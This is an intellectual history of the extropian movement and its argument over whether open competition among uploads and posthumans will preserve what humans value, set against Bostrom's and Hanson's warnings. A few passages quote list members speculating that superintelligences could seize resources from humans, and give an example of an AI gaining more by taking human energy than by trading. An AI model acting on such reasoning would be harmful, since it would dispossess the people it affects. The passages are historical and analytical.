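# Extropian trust in spontaneous order and the call to steer posthuman evolution

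## Who the extropians were and what the dispute was about

The extropians were a small, mostly American circle of futurists, active between 1988 and 2006, who wanted people to use technology to live far longer, think far better and eventually become more than human. The general outlook is called transhumanism. Most extropians were also libertarians, and they expected progress past the human stage to come from free individuals who trade, experiment and compete, with nobody in charge of the result. From the late 1990s some people in the same circle, above all the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued against this confidence. They said that once people can copy and edit minds, competition among those minds could eliminate most of what makes a future worth having.

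### A magazine, an institute and a mailing list

Max More, the movement's founder, grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor. Much of the personal detail about him comes from McClellan (1995), *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story in the British newspaper *The Observer*. According to the article, he read X-Men comics as a boy and, as a student of philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes its clients after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. More then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met Tom Bell there, who wrote under the name T. O. Morrow. Both men chose their new surnames deliberately, and Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, quotes More's 1994 explanation that his would be "a constant reminder to keep moving forward".

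Bell coined the word "extropy" in 1988 as a play on entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defines it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. The term is a metaphor, and nobody proposed a way to measure it. The *Principles* were the movement's statement of values, which More revised several times. The value that matters most for what follows is spontaneous order, which arises when many people pursue their own plans under general rules, without a central planner.

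*The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew some of the members, reports that the first issue of *Extropy* magazine appeared in August or September 1988 in fifty copies. More and Bell edited it together at first. Seventeen issues appeared up to 1996. Reboil's *Extropy* lists their contents, which included articles on freezing the dead, molecular machines and wormholes alongside Bell's "Privately Produced Law" and More's "Order Without Orderers". The economist Robin Hanson wrote on "idea futures", markets in which people bet on whether a claim will turn out to be true, and the programmer Hal Finney wrote on electronic cash.

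The Extropy Institute came next, though accounts of the year differ. Vita-More (2006), in *ANNOUNCE*, the letter in which the institute's last president closed it, puts the founding in 1990. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, gives 1992, as does Bostrom. The later year is more likely, since the magazine announced the launch only in its ninth issue, three issues after it first printed the *Principles*. More later said, in a comment on an essay from Roots of Progress, that two graduate students with no money had started the institute, and that he did not recommend starting an organisation that way.

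The extropians' most important institution was an email list. More (1996) recalled in *Re: History/archive of list* that Perry Metzger started it in August 1991 and soon handed it over. The list had no moderator, and it was private until 1996, partly so that people could speak without their words reaching an employer. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom remembers occasional interesting ideas among large quantities of "silly, mistaken, or outright offensive stuff", and says his own postings included all of these.

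The forum was small but had notable participants. Finney joined in the first month. Hanson was a regular, and McClellan singled him out as the movement's chief thinker. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden, where a sister group had grown out of another mailing list and became a formal association in 1996. Bostrom, then a student in London, posted occasionally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, still a teenager, was on the list by November 1996, when he announced an essay on the Singularity, the point at which intelligence greater than human comes into being. The announcement, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. Ten days later he wrote to a man who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, told him that many extropians had talked of introducing him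 to the group during a minor debate on the list, but nobody had done so because "actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to them.

In August 1996 Finney pointed out on the list that an early version of the *Principles* had "Cooperative Diversity" in place of spontaneous order. He thought "Cooperative Diversity" might be the better term, since in some sense everything that happens is spontaneous, and by that standard governments are spontaneous orders too. More (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, replied that the term has to exclude something to mean anything. Property rights and prices create the order in a market, but he could not say what rules did so in the rise of governments. He granted, however, that spontaneously ordering processes "can produce results that themselves are inimical to spontaneous order". This was a large concession, and critics of the extropian position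 later built on much the same idea without citing him.

The other exchange took place in September 1998, when the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had popularized the idea of the Singularity, joined the list for a debate. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued for two weeks over whether present-day humans can understand or predict anything about the minds that may succeed them. The answer matters to the dispute because nobody can sensibly steer or trust a process if nothing about it can be known in advance.

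### How large the movement was, and how it looked from outside

In early 1995 the institute had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people followed the mailing list. McClellan got these figures at a meeting in a suburban Los Angeles apartment, where members were discussing the institute's finances. The institute's office was an upstairs room in More's flat. Goertzel says the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, but he names no source, and the number is hard to reconcile with More's admission that the organisation was just scraping by. The conferences were also small. The third, in San Jose in August 1997, had 165 attendees.

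Most of the movement's activity took place on its mailing list, which was busier than the membership figures suggest. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a browsing tool that a reader of the forum LessWrong built in 2026, at first covered only the original list, which had about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 45 messages a day. Its maker then added the successor list, bringing the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years.

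McClellan found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, many of whom had come to the movement through cryonics (the freezing of the dead). They greeted each other with "Upward and Outward!", had a handshake that ended with a leap at the ceiling, and adopted names such as Jay Prime Positive. His tone is teasing, and the headline text describes a Californian cult. But he also reported that More argued his wild ideas so calmly that a listener was drawn in, and that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same things. A newspaper feature is weak evidence of what a movement believed, though better evidence of its reputation. Bostrom mentions the air of "cultishness" that some critics saw as one reason for founding the more academic World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

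Accounts of the extropians' politics agree more than they seem to. *Extropy Institute Closes*, a notice in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, notes that the institute formally avoided any particular political philosophy but attracted many libertarian-leaning supporters. Goertzel, who disliked the politics, thought the great majority of extropians wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. The ten books that *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* recommends to beginners include Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for a society without a state, but also Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*.

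The institute closed in 2006. Its president, Natasha Vita-More, announced on 3 May that the board had voted unanimously to close it because the board considered its mission "essentially completed". A former board member, writing for the Lifeboat Foundation, adds that the institute had little financial support, which fits what McClellan saw eleven years earlier. The mailing list continued on a new platform.

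| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | More and Bell publish the first issue of *Extropy* |
| about 1990 | The magazine prints the first *Extropian Principles* |
| 1991 | Metzger starts the extropians mailing list |
| 1992 | More and Bell found the Extropy Institute |
| 1994 | The institute holds its first conference; Hanson publishes "If Uploads Come First" in *Extropy* |
| 1995 | *The Observer* runs McClellan's cover story |
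| 1996 | The list becomes public; the last printed issue of *Extropy* appears |
| 1998 | Bostrom and David Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association; More issues version 3.0 of the *Principles* |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky sets up a separate list for "Singularitarians", who want to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence deliberately |
| 2001 | The institute holds its fifth and last Extro conference |
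| 2004 | Bostrom publishes "The Future of Human Evolution", his main statement of the case against unsteered competition |
| 2006 | The Extropy Institute closes |

### Transhuman, posthuman, upload

A *posthuman* is a being descended from humans, or made by them, with what Bostrom calls "vastly greater capacities" than any present person has. It could be a person whose body no longer ages and whose memory never fails, or a mind with no biological body. *Transhuman* describes the stage between human and posthuman. The futurist FM-2030 (born F. M. Esfandiary) used it as short for "transitional human" and counted plastic surgery, frequent air travel and the rejection of traditional family values among the signs, though Bostrom notes that he never explained why a nose job brings anyone closer to posthumanity. Members used the two words for successive stages. Romana Machado, who worked at Apple,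 told McClellan that she was not yet thinking about being posthuman, only about being transhuman or making the most of herself as a human.

An *upload* is a mind that runs on a computer as a detailed copy of a particular brain. In Bostrom's description, technicians would first scan a brain finely enough to record its structure, perhaps by imaging thin slices of it under powerful microscopes. They would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computer models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, they would run the model on a powerful computer. If this worked, the upload would have the original person's memories and personality, and could live in a robot body or a virtual world. Nobody has done this with a human brain, and transhumanists disagree about whether the upload would be conscious and whether the original person would survive the transfer.

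Uploads matter to the dispute because they are software, which an operator can copy as easily as a file. Jay Prime Positive told McClellan that he looked forward to having several bodies and several copies of himself, which he saw as a personal convenience. Economists like Hanson saw that copying would also change how populations grow. Raising and educating a human worker takes about twenty years, whereas a trained upload would only need to be copied.

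### Selection and fitness

*Selection* is the process by which types that reproduce or gain resources faster come to make up a larger share of a population. The best-known cases are biological, but selection doesn't require genes, only things that differ, pass on their differences, and multiply at different rates.

Take the bakeries of a large city. Ninety of them are content with one shop and a quiet life, and as a group they grow by 5 per cent a year as new owners copy the format. Ten belong to a kind of owner who puts every spare penny into opening another branch, and that group grows by 10 per cent. If *p* is the share of the expanding kind, and the two kinds multiply each year by *a* and *b*, then next year's share is

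*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

Starting from *p* = 0.10, with *a* = 1.10 and *b* = 1.05, the expanding kind has a little over half of all shops after fifty years and about 92 per cent after a hundred. No baker changed his mind, and nobody planned the outcome. The formula has no term for the quality of the bread or for whether the bakers enjoy their work, so these affect the result only to the extent that they affect *a* and *b*.

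The *fitness* of a type, represented here by *a* and *b*, is how fast it multiplies compared with its rivals under given conditions. It does not measure merit. The *fitness function* is the rule that determines those rates, and nature and social institutions together set it. Suppose the expanding bakeries grow faster because they trade on Sundays. A law closing all shops on Sundays would remove that advantage, and the other kind would hold its ground. The legislators would have changed what success depends on without choosing which bakeries succeed.

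Extropians welcomed selection in general terms. The FAQ says that selection "must be allowed to take place for progress to occur", and that enforced equality of outcome brings stagnation. It does not specify which fitness function selection should use, and much of the later argument depends on that omission.

### The question in dispute

Suppose that people can copy and edit minds, and that the copies compete for work, money and computing power. Some will multiply faster than others. The fastest may be wise, curious and kind, because such minds are good at dealing with one another. Or they may work without rest, want nothing for themselves and perhaps feel nothing, because rest and private wants take time that a rival could spend on growth. Firms and customs have long been subject to selection, but the people inside the firms stayed roughly the same. With uploads, selection would act on the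 people themselves. The problem is whether the things we value would survive this selection if nobody steered it.

Max More and most other extropians argued that open competition deserves trust as long as general rules protect property and consent, and that a central authority over the process would be the greater danger. Bostrom replied that this trust rests on a hopeful reading of the past, and that only deliberate coordination can keep the outcome good. A few writers dismissed the worry that something else might outcompete us and our values. In their view, whatever wins is the rightful heir, and we have no standing to complain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose books and articles extropians admired, came close to saying this.

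The people in these disputes had much in common. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studies mainly American sources since the 1960s and sorts transhumanist futures into three kinds: Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. She treats all three as descendants of postwar liberalism. Her categories do not match the three answers neatly, but the spontaneous future, which relies on the market to organise scattered knowledge, is recognisably the extropians'. The scalar future, which adds up individual interests over the very long term, is close to Bostrom's thinking.

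## The extropian case for open competition among enhanced minds

On 25 July 1996, Max More posted the *Extropian Principles* to the mailing list because many newer subscribers might never have read them. This version, 2.6, dated from January of that year and listed five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. In the 1998 version, More used the label "perpetual progress" and replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society".

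### The five principles in 1996

Boundless expansion means seeking more intelligence and wisdom, an unlimited lifespan, and the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on what a person can become. More expected the objection that the Earth is finite and answered it with economics. When a resource grows scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to use less of it, find substitutes and invent alternatives. Migration into space would later provide far more energy and materials. He wanted to handle pollution the same way. McClellan (1995), in *Up, up and away*, the *Ottawa Citizen* version of his profile, reports More's proposal to privatise even the air.

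Under self-transformation, More urged people to use technology to improve themselves physically, intellectually and morally. The means he listed include meditation, learning techniques, drugs that sharpen thinking, direct links between brains and computers, and eventually uploading. He wanted each person to judge the risks of such experiments alone and to answer for the result. "We seek neither to rule others nor to be ruled", he wrote, and he considered state regulation of the safety of self-experiments a way of being ruled.

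Dynamic optimism is confidence that leads people to work for progress. Max More saw science accelerating, living standards rising, and more researchers working on ageing, medicine and computing than in all earlier history. He expected this progress to continue, but not without effort. He classed Dr Pangloss's optimism with religious faith because it leaves people waiting for progress to be given to them. Intelligent technology supplies the means of progress. People would "co-evolve with the products of our minds" and eventually merge with them, so future enhanced minds would be more a continuation of present people than rivals built by strangers.

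People of very different politics could accept these four principles. Someone could want to live long, think better and merge with machines, and also want a world agency to supervise it all. Spontaneous order is a claim about how societies work, so it needs its own argument. According to More, humanity was moving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards many independent centres of power whose plans the market would coordinate.

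His definition of extropy in this version also bears on the later quarrel with Bostrom. He called it a measure of "intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". A future full of identical workers who felt nothing would have plenty of intelligence and energy but little diversity, and little experience if that word covers conscious life. Extropians therefore cared about avoiding such an outcome, and they had reasons to expect that open competition would avoid it.

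### What no planner can know

More had made the case for spontaneous order five years earlier in *Order Without Orderers* (More, 1991), published in the seventh issue of *Extropy*. He distinguished it from constructed order, which somebody designs, such as a car or the structure of a company. Nobody designs a spontaneous order, such as a crystal, a language or a market, although somebody may create the conditions for it. He took the distinction from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used the Greek words *taxis* for a made order and *cosmos* for a grown one. The idea is older than Hayek. In *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, a survey in More's bibliography, Barry describes a long tradition that twentieth-century social science had almost forgotten. He suspects that the rival belief, that people can design their institutions rationally from scratch, owed some of its appeal to the success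 of the physical sciences.

More argued that a spontaneous order arises when the parts of a system follow the right kind of rules. In a market these rules are property rights, and the most basic is self-ownership, each person's right to live, think and choose a way of life while respecting the same right in others. Force is justified only against people who break the rules by theft, assault or fraud, and offenders mainly owe their victims restitution. Because the system as a whole has no goal, people with opposed goals can all use it, much as people with opposed opinions can argue in the same language.

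The case against a central planner starts from the fact that knowledge is spread across a society. A shopkeeper knows which customers will wait and which will walk out, and a mechanic can hear that a bearing is about to fail. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can act on it but cannot put it into words, so a planner could learn little of it even from someone eager to help. Officials also struggle with things they can count. As More pointed out, governments publish figures for output and employment and then revise them, often by a wide margin, and the economy has moved on by the time anyone acts on them.

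Prices make it unnecessary to collect the knowledge in one place. Hayek's well-known example is tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises. Buyers all over the world then use less of it and look for substitutes, though hardly any of them know why the price rose. The mechanic's skill is likewise reflected in what she charges and how many customers she keeps, and she never has to explain it to anyone. More concluded that price signals "embody more information than any person or organization could ever gather".

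Competition also exposes mistakes. Nobody knows beforehand which drug, machine or way of life will turn out well, so people have to try many. Where they are free to do so, those who back a failure lose their own money and others copy the successes. Under a single plan, everyone shares the planner's mistake, and nobody can recognise it by comparing it with a rival attempt. Hayek called competition a "discovery procedure" for this reason. In the 1998 *Principles* More called it "social parallel processing", after computers that work on many parts of a problem at once.

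People learn from their choices only if they experience the results. More wrote in 1996 that "compulsion breeds ignorance" because it weakens the connection between people's choices and the consequences they face. His main example in 1991 was the US Food and Drug Administration, which he wanted to abolish. He held that its restrictions caused many thousands of early deaths a year, citing the economist Milton Friedman for the analysis. He did not weigh these deaths against those the agency prevents, so the example illustrates his principle but does not establish it.

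The same connection breaks when people push costs onto others. More wanted polluters to pay through consistently enforced property rights, and parents to carry the social costs of having children, starting with an end to tax subsidies for larger families. He was thinking of a planet whose inhabitants no longer die of old age. The rule would matter far more for uploads, since under it someone who made a thousand copies of a mind would have to provide for all of them.

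More did not think a posthuman planner could succeed where human planners fail. In 1991 he held that the task would defeat planners however powerful their computers. A better reason, given in the 1998 text, is that no group of experts can control a society of "other individuals like themselves". If planners become cleverer, so do the people whose behaviour they must predict. This argument works well among equals but less well when one mind is far ahead of the rest. Uploading would also weaken the point about tacit knowledge, because a planner could control ten thousand copies of the mechanic, each with her skill, without anyone putting that skill into words. But the copies would work in different workshops and notice different things, so the planner would still have to gather what they notice.

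In July 1996, Ben Goertzel objected to More's case for markets, arguing that a complex economy can settle into many different states and that nothing guarantees it will settle into the best one. More agreed that free markets may not pick the best result, but maintained that they pick better ones than any other known system. He also saw no way to determine what a good result is except through the free choices of individuals contracting with one another. By that standard, an outcome that everybody reached by consent cannot count as bad, whatever it contains. Someone who worries about where a long series of free choices might lead will want another standard, and much of the disagreement with Bostrom is over which standard to use.

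### Law as something people buy

A market depends on rules that somebody has to make and enforce. Max More left open whether that requires a state. In the same issue of the magazine, his co-founder Tom Bell argued in *Privately Produced Law* (1991) that it does not. Bell proposed that courts and legal codes should compete for customers, and he called such a system polycentric. In a later message to another mailing list, he defined the word as "overlapping authorities in free and open competition" and said he believed Polanyi had coined it.

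Bell again started from Hayek, who held that rules of conduct are older than courts, written law and even the idea of law. Only groups whose members refrained from violence, theft and deceit could live together, so the rules that survived were those that make social life possible. One of Bell's examples is Anglo-Saxon England, where ten or twelve kinsmen or neighbours stood surety for one another and paid the fines of any member who broke the law. This gave them a strong interest in keeping each other honest and in expelling anyone who would not reform. A person without sureties could hardly function away from his own land, because nobody would deal with him. Bell's other examples include the Kapauku of New Guinea, medieval Iceland, which the economist David Friedman had studied, and the American arbitration services that handled some 90,000 disputes in 1989.

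Bell's proposal for the future works through insurance. Suppose a builder takes a customer's money, never finishes the house and refuses to go to court. The customer files a claim with her legal insurer, which pays for her loss, takes over her right to compensation, and arranges a hearing with the builder's insurer. If the builder loses, his premiums rise sharply or his insurer drops him, and other companies learn why from a shared credit bureau. If he has no insurer, most people will already have refused to do business with him, but the customer's insurer can still pursue him or sell the claim to a private police agency or a bounty hunter. Whoever catches him wants money and gains nothing from his suffering, so they will seize his assets or part of his wages, and at worst put him in a workhouse until he has paid.

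Customers would determine the content of the law, because they would choose their courts and the two sides of a dispute would have to agree on one. Bell expected most courts to converge on a basic code against aggression. His reason, borrowed from Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, was that people will pay more to be left alone than anyone will pay to push them around. He also expected the system to stay peaceful. A state can finance a war out of taxes, but a private agency would have to recover the cost from its customers, who could leave for a cheaper and more peaceful competitor. A would-be dictator would have no capital city to seize and would face every other agency at once.

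Competing courts had an obvious appeal for people who expected new kinds of mind, because the courts could work out rules as cases came up. No legislature can write good rules in advance for beings that do not yet exist. Bell himself, though, called his picture of the future highly speculative, said nobody could guarantee that it would work, and declined the label of anarcho-capitalist.

Bell's own history also counts against his argument. Medieval Europe had the kind of legal competition he recommended. Church, town, manorial, feudal and merchant courts all competed for business, and a serf could run to the town court for protection against his master. Royal law displaced nearly all of them. Kings could subsidise their courts out of taxes and use more force than their rivals could, and Bell mentions that Henry II settled his dispute with the archbishop Thomas Becket by having him killed.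 Bell told this history to show how state law grew out of conquest and taxation, but it also shows open competition among legal systems ending in a monopoly, even though power was widely dispersed at the start. He expected would-be dictators to fail in future mainly because power would be dispersed.

Others in the same circle also saw difficulties. Hal Finney pointed out in 1997 that private law need not be libertarian. If a large majority despises a particular freedom, he argued, buying that freedom may cost more than anyone can afford. Robin Hanson looked for a compromise in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*. He thought the main danger was that private law firms might collude on a large scale and bring about war or tyranny, so he suggested leaving enforcement, judgment and the choice of law to private firms under the anti-trust supervision of a central government. The extropians also tried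 out competing legal codes among themselves. The experiment was not very successful, according to the *Cyphernomicon*, a compendium from the cypherpunks, who promoted encryption to defend privacy.

### From markets to genes, programs and brains

More thought spontaneous order operated far beyond economics. Biological evolution follows the rules of physics and genetics and produces complex organisms without a designer. Ecosystems regulate themselves. Memes, meaning ideas, tunes, habits and other patterns that people copy from one another, vary and spread in a similar way. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation, each cell on a grid switches on or off according to the state of its neighbours, and gliders and other moving shapes appear that nobody wrote into the program. More also saw spontaneous order in the brain, which has no central processor, and even in quantum mechanics, where the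 countless possible paths of a large object cancel out and leave the single path that Newton's laws predict. When a list member remarked in 1996 that extropians seemed to use the phrase only for societies, Anders Sandberg answered that this was merely the use that produced the most messages, and More agreed.

The most practical case came from computing, where More drew on a proposal by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler for "agoric" systems, from the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs in such a system would own their data, in that no other program could alter it, and would bid against each other for memory and storage, paying more at busy times. Programmers could combine other people's components without understanding how they worked, and prices would direct computing power to the programs whose users valued it most.

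This long list of examples gave extropians much of their confidence in the doctrine. More compared people who believe in God because they cannot imagine life existing without a designer to socialists who cannot imagine an economy without somebody in charge. He thought this might explain why so many extropians were both atheists and free marketeers. He also told McClellan that research into complex systems supported his economics and pointed to "a system without people in the middle".

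The examples show that complicated order can arise without a designer, but not that the order will be good for those who live in it. In More's market, each exchange takes place because both sides expect to gain, and property rights rule out other ways of getting rich. Biological evolution has no such filter, and animals do not consent to the competition that can starve them. More himself noted a related difference. When a meme fails, usually only the idea dies and the person who held it lives on, although he made an exception for kamikaze pilots and the followers of the cult leader Jim Jones. An upload would be in the idea's position, because the upload itself is what others copy or stop copying.

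The same difficulty appears in More's favourite experiment. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a tournament in which computer programs submitted by different people met repeatedly in pairs and could each time cooperate or cheat. Tit-For-Tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move, scored best. When successful programs multiplied, it came to dominate the population, though nobody had written that result into the simulation. But Axelrod had fixed the points for cooperating and cheating, and had made sure that the players would meet again. Cooperation spread because the fitness function rewarded it. Whether decent posthumans will flourish likewise depends on what their fitness function will reward, and the existence of spontaneous order in general does not settle that.

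Members pressed More on what counted as a spontaneous order in August 1996, after he posted the *Principles*. Sarah Marr suspected that he called an order spontaneous only when he liked it. More denied this and said that extropians need not judge every spontaneous order to be good. Daugherty (1996), in *Spontaneous Order*, thought that existing governments were spontaneous orders too, since rival groups frustrate each other's plans until the result is one that nobody intended. More excluded governments on the ground that false beliefs and random circumstances had helped to produce them, but Peter McCluskey could not see how either was inconsistent with spontaneous order. More answered another critic with the example of the corporation, a deliberately designed body that the undesigned market produces. The definition is still disputed, and an article defending the idea on the economics website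 Econlib acknowledges that some respectable academics call it incoherent.

If More was right about corporations, a spontaneous process can produce designed and hierarchical things. Nothing in his account limits their size.

### Why posthumans would keep to the rules

The extropians needed further reasons to expect the market order to survive a change in the people who make it up. Max More offered several, based on traits he thought posthumans would have.

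Max More put the right of self-ownership first. The right does not depend on having a human body, so he could extend it to any being with purposes of its own. His only restriction on self-experimenters was that they not interfere with others' development. He warned against replacing old prejudices such as racism with a new fear of species that branch off from *Homo sapiens*, and he expected the branching to be slow. Trade and conversation would keep most people close to the familiar body for a long time, and early improvements would be modest ones such as stronger skulls, synthetic organs and extra memory. Stranger forms would appear later, in distant space habitats. A gradual transition gives customs and courts time to adapt. Three years later, Hanson worked out the economics of copying uploads and saw that it could be much faster.

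His most original argument was based on long life. In a prisoner's dilemma, the game Axelrod's programs played, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Suppose each earns 3 points a round when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 5 and his victim gets nothing. Let *w* be the chance, after each round, that the two will meet again, and suppose a victim never trusts a cheat a second time. A player who always cooperates can expect 3 / (1 − *w*) points in total, and one who cheats from the start can expect 5 + *w* / (1 − *w*).

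With *w* at 0.3, cheating earns about 5.4 points and cooperating about 4.3. The totals are equal at 0.5, and at 0.9 cooperating earns 30 points and cheating 14. Axelrod called raising *w* "enlarging the shadow of the future", and More saw that abolishing natural death would enlarge it enormously. People who expected to live for centuries would be more reluctant to commit fraud. Computer networks would preserve their records and make them available everywhere, so a swindler could no longer start over in another town, and boycotts would become effective again. In the 1996 *Principles*, More also expected longer lives to make people wiser and less reckless with the environment.

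The arithmetic supports his argument when the players are evenly matched. A player who can destroy the other, or take everything the other owns, need not fear retaliation in a later round. A small victim's boycott also does little harm to a partner a million times richer. Long life rewards foresight, but foresight would lead a very strong mind to treat a weak one well only if the weak one, or somebody acting for it, could still punish mistreatment.

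Extropians valued diversity partly because it aids discovery. People who transform themselves in different directions will learn things that no single programme would have uncovered, and in a free society they have reasons to share what they learn. Diversity also protects against mistakes. If one way of redesigning the mind has a hidden flaw, such as a loss of curiosity or an inability to stop working, people who chose other ways will still be there to notice it, whereas a mandatory design would give everyone the flaw. This protection lasts as long as competition leaves several kinds of mind in existence.

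Space settlement would make it easier for people to leave a society whose rules they dislike, because a crowded planet with fixed borders offers few places to go. Max More imagined habitats founded by people who shared a political view, a religion or a preferred kind of body, along with larger mixed cities. He compared this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "framework for utopia", under which many communities try out their own ideas of the good life. A community that treated its members badly would lose them, provided they could afford to leave and nobody stopped them. He suggested that extropians might spend the next few centuries designing and financing a space settlement of their own, which he named "Extropolis".

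### Trade between very unequal minds

The obvious worry is that vastly superior minds might have no use for the rest of us, and the mailing list argued about it in August 1999. Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, wrote that superintelligences bent on controlling the hardware they run on would multiply and the others would become food. He thought that expecting them to do anything with humanity except grind it up for spare atoms was close to religious faith. Sandberg asked him about comparative advantage, the economists' explanation of why trade is worthwhile even with people who are worse at everything. Several members then explained the law to the list, including Bradbury (1999) in *SI Comparative Advantage*. In a follow-up, also titled *SI Comparative Advantage*, Sandberg (1999) concluded that it makes economic sense to have even "lesser" creatures in the economy.

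To illustrate the law, suppose a posthuman can produce 1,000 machine designs or carry out 100 repairs in a day, while an unenhanced human can produce one design or carry out two repairs. The posthuman is a thousand times better at designing and fifty times better at repairing. However, she gives up ten designs for each repair she carries out, while the human gives up only half a design.

Suppose the posthuman needs 20 repairs a day. If she does them all herself, they take a fifth of the day and leave time for 800 designs. The human, working alone, splits the day and gets one repair and half a design. If the human instead spends the whole day on repairs, the human can keep one and trade the other to the posthuman for five designs. She then does the other 19 repairs herself, which leaves time for 810 designs, and gives five of them to the human.

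| | Posthuman has | Human has |
|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 20 repairs, 800 designs | 1 repair, 0.5 designs |
| With trade | 20 repairs, 805 designs | 1 repair, 5 designs |

Both are better off, and would be at any price for a repair between half a design and ten designs. The human can do a repair in the time he needs for half a design, while the posthuman could complete ten designs in the time a repair takes her. The gain comes from this difference, not from either side's level of skill. If the posthuman became a thousand times faster at both tasks, the human could still sell repairs at the same price. If instead she became as good at repairs relative to designs as the human is, and could do 2,000 repairs a day, the difference would disappear and the trade would stop.

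The trade gives the human ten times as many designs as before but the posthuman well under one per cent more, so a little trouble in arranging it would be enough to put her off. A message in the 1999 thread claimed that all traders would be strictly worse off if the worst producers stopped producing. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees "are not famous for migrating to janitorial jobs". His more serious objection was that the claim fails if the worst producers hold resources that the best producers could use more efficiently.

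Measuring production in hours of work hides this, because one party can take another's energy but not its hours. In an example from the post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human makes a video and sells it to the AI for two hamburgers, each side gets what it buys for half the energy of making it. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the human used to make one. It gains 10 joules by trading, and it would gain 10,000 by taking the human's energy.

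The posthuman keeps trading because of the rule against taking. Comparative advantage implies that a strong mind which respects property will find something to buy from a weak one, but it doesn't explain why the strong mind should respect property. To explain that, the extropians had to appeal to long lives, reputation and competing protection agencies. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the weak mind can earn a living. The human in the example does well because five designs are worth having, but the law would still hold if they were worth less than a meal.

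Superior minds might also trade less with each other than the extropians hoped. Bradbury thought that nobody would ship goods between the stars, since advanced minds could build any object on the spot from its design. They would have only designs to sell, and without a galactic patent law a buyer could copy a design, or work it out unaided, instead of paying for it. He concluded that delays and shrinking markets would turn comparative advantage into "a no-op", programmers' slang for an instruction that does nothing, though he allowed for some trade in gossip and news. Sandberg was more hopeful, and took up Moravec's suggestion that superintelligences could sell each other new shortcuts for solving hard problems, such as how to coordinate the countless fingers of a robot that branches like a bush.

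### Planned order and caution

More saw a place for both spontaneous and deliberate order. "Both types of order have their place", he wrote in the 1996 *Principles*, though he complained that people undervalue the spontaneous type. Writing an essay takes deliberate thought. Firms run on deliberate plans, and a market contains thousands of firms. He preferred spontaneous order for economies and societies as a whole, and when Marr pressed him, he called the best mix of the two at each level "a fascinating question".

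He also qualified his enthusiasm for technology. Extropians "favor careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", he wrote, though in the same sentence he rejected stifling progress or shrinking from the unfamiliar. He left caution to inventors and users rather than to any institution, expecting them to be careful out of self-interest and because they would bear the consequences. This is reasonable when an experiment can harm only the person who runs it, but much less reassuring when one person's mistake can harm everybody. His case against regulation depends on people bearing the consequences of their own choices, and in that situation the consequences fall mainly on others.

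*Order Without Orderers* includes an example that fits neither of More's categories neatly, an artificial ecosystem whose makers want interesting new forms of life but don't know which forms will evolve. More thought that such a system might count as partly designed and partly spontaneous, because its makers choose the conditions for a purpose and leave the results open. The same description fits a society that chooses its property rules by considering which kinds of mind will flourish under them.

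## The warning that competition could remove what makes life valuable

The first detailed challenge to the extropians' confidence came from inside their own circle. It began when the economist Robin Hanson tried to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. His answer involved a race always led by the colonists who keep nothing for themselves. Nick Bostrom commented on a draft, and over the next six years he extended the idea from space colonists to competing minds in general.

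### The race for empty stars

A commons is land that nobody owns and anyone may use. People tend to use it up, because whoever holds back leaves more for the others. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, treated the stars as a commons. In his model, a wave of colonists spreads outwards from one origin. They travel as "seeds", land at "oases" such as the surroundings of a star, grow a colony there, and launch new seeds towards oases further out. Nobody enforces property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson also assumed that the colonies have different values and act independently, and that the process has been running for a long time.

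Under these assumptions he could predict how colonists at the frontier behave without knowing what the first colonists wanted, because the only people at the frontier are those whose ancestors kept up with it. Colonists who like to settle down may be happy and numerous, but they live behind the frontier.

Suppose that each frontier colony could, on average, plant more than one new colony. Some colonies could then give up a little of that growth to launch earlier or fly further, and their descendants would pull ahead. The old frontier would no longer be the frontier. This can go on until there is no growth left to trade for speed. In simplified form, if a colony has resources *R*, each seed costs *C* to launch, and *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, the colony can expect to found

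*R* / (*C* × *A*)

new colonies. The frontier moves at the highest speed that keeps this number from falling below 1, and at that speed it is exactly 1. However many seeds a colony launches, only one of them, on average, lives to found another.

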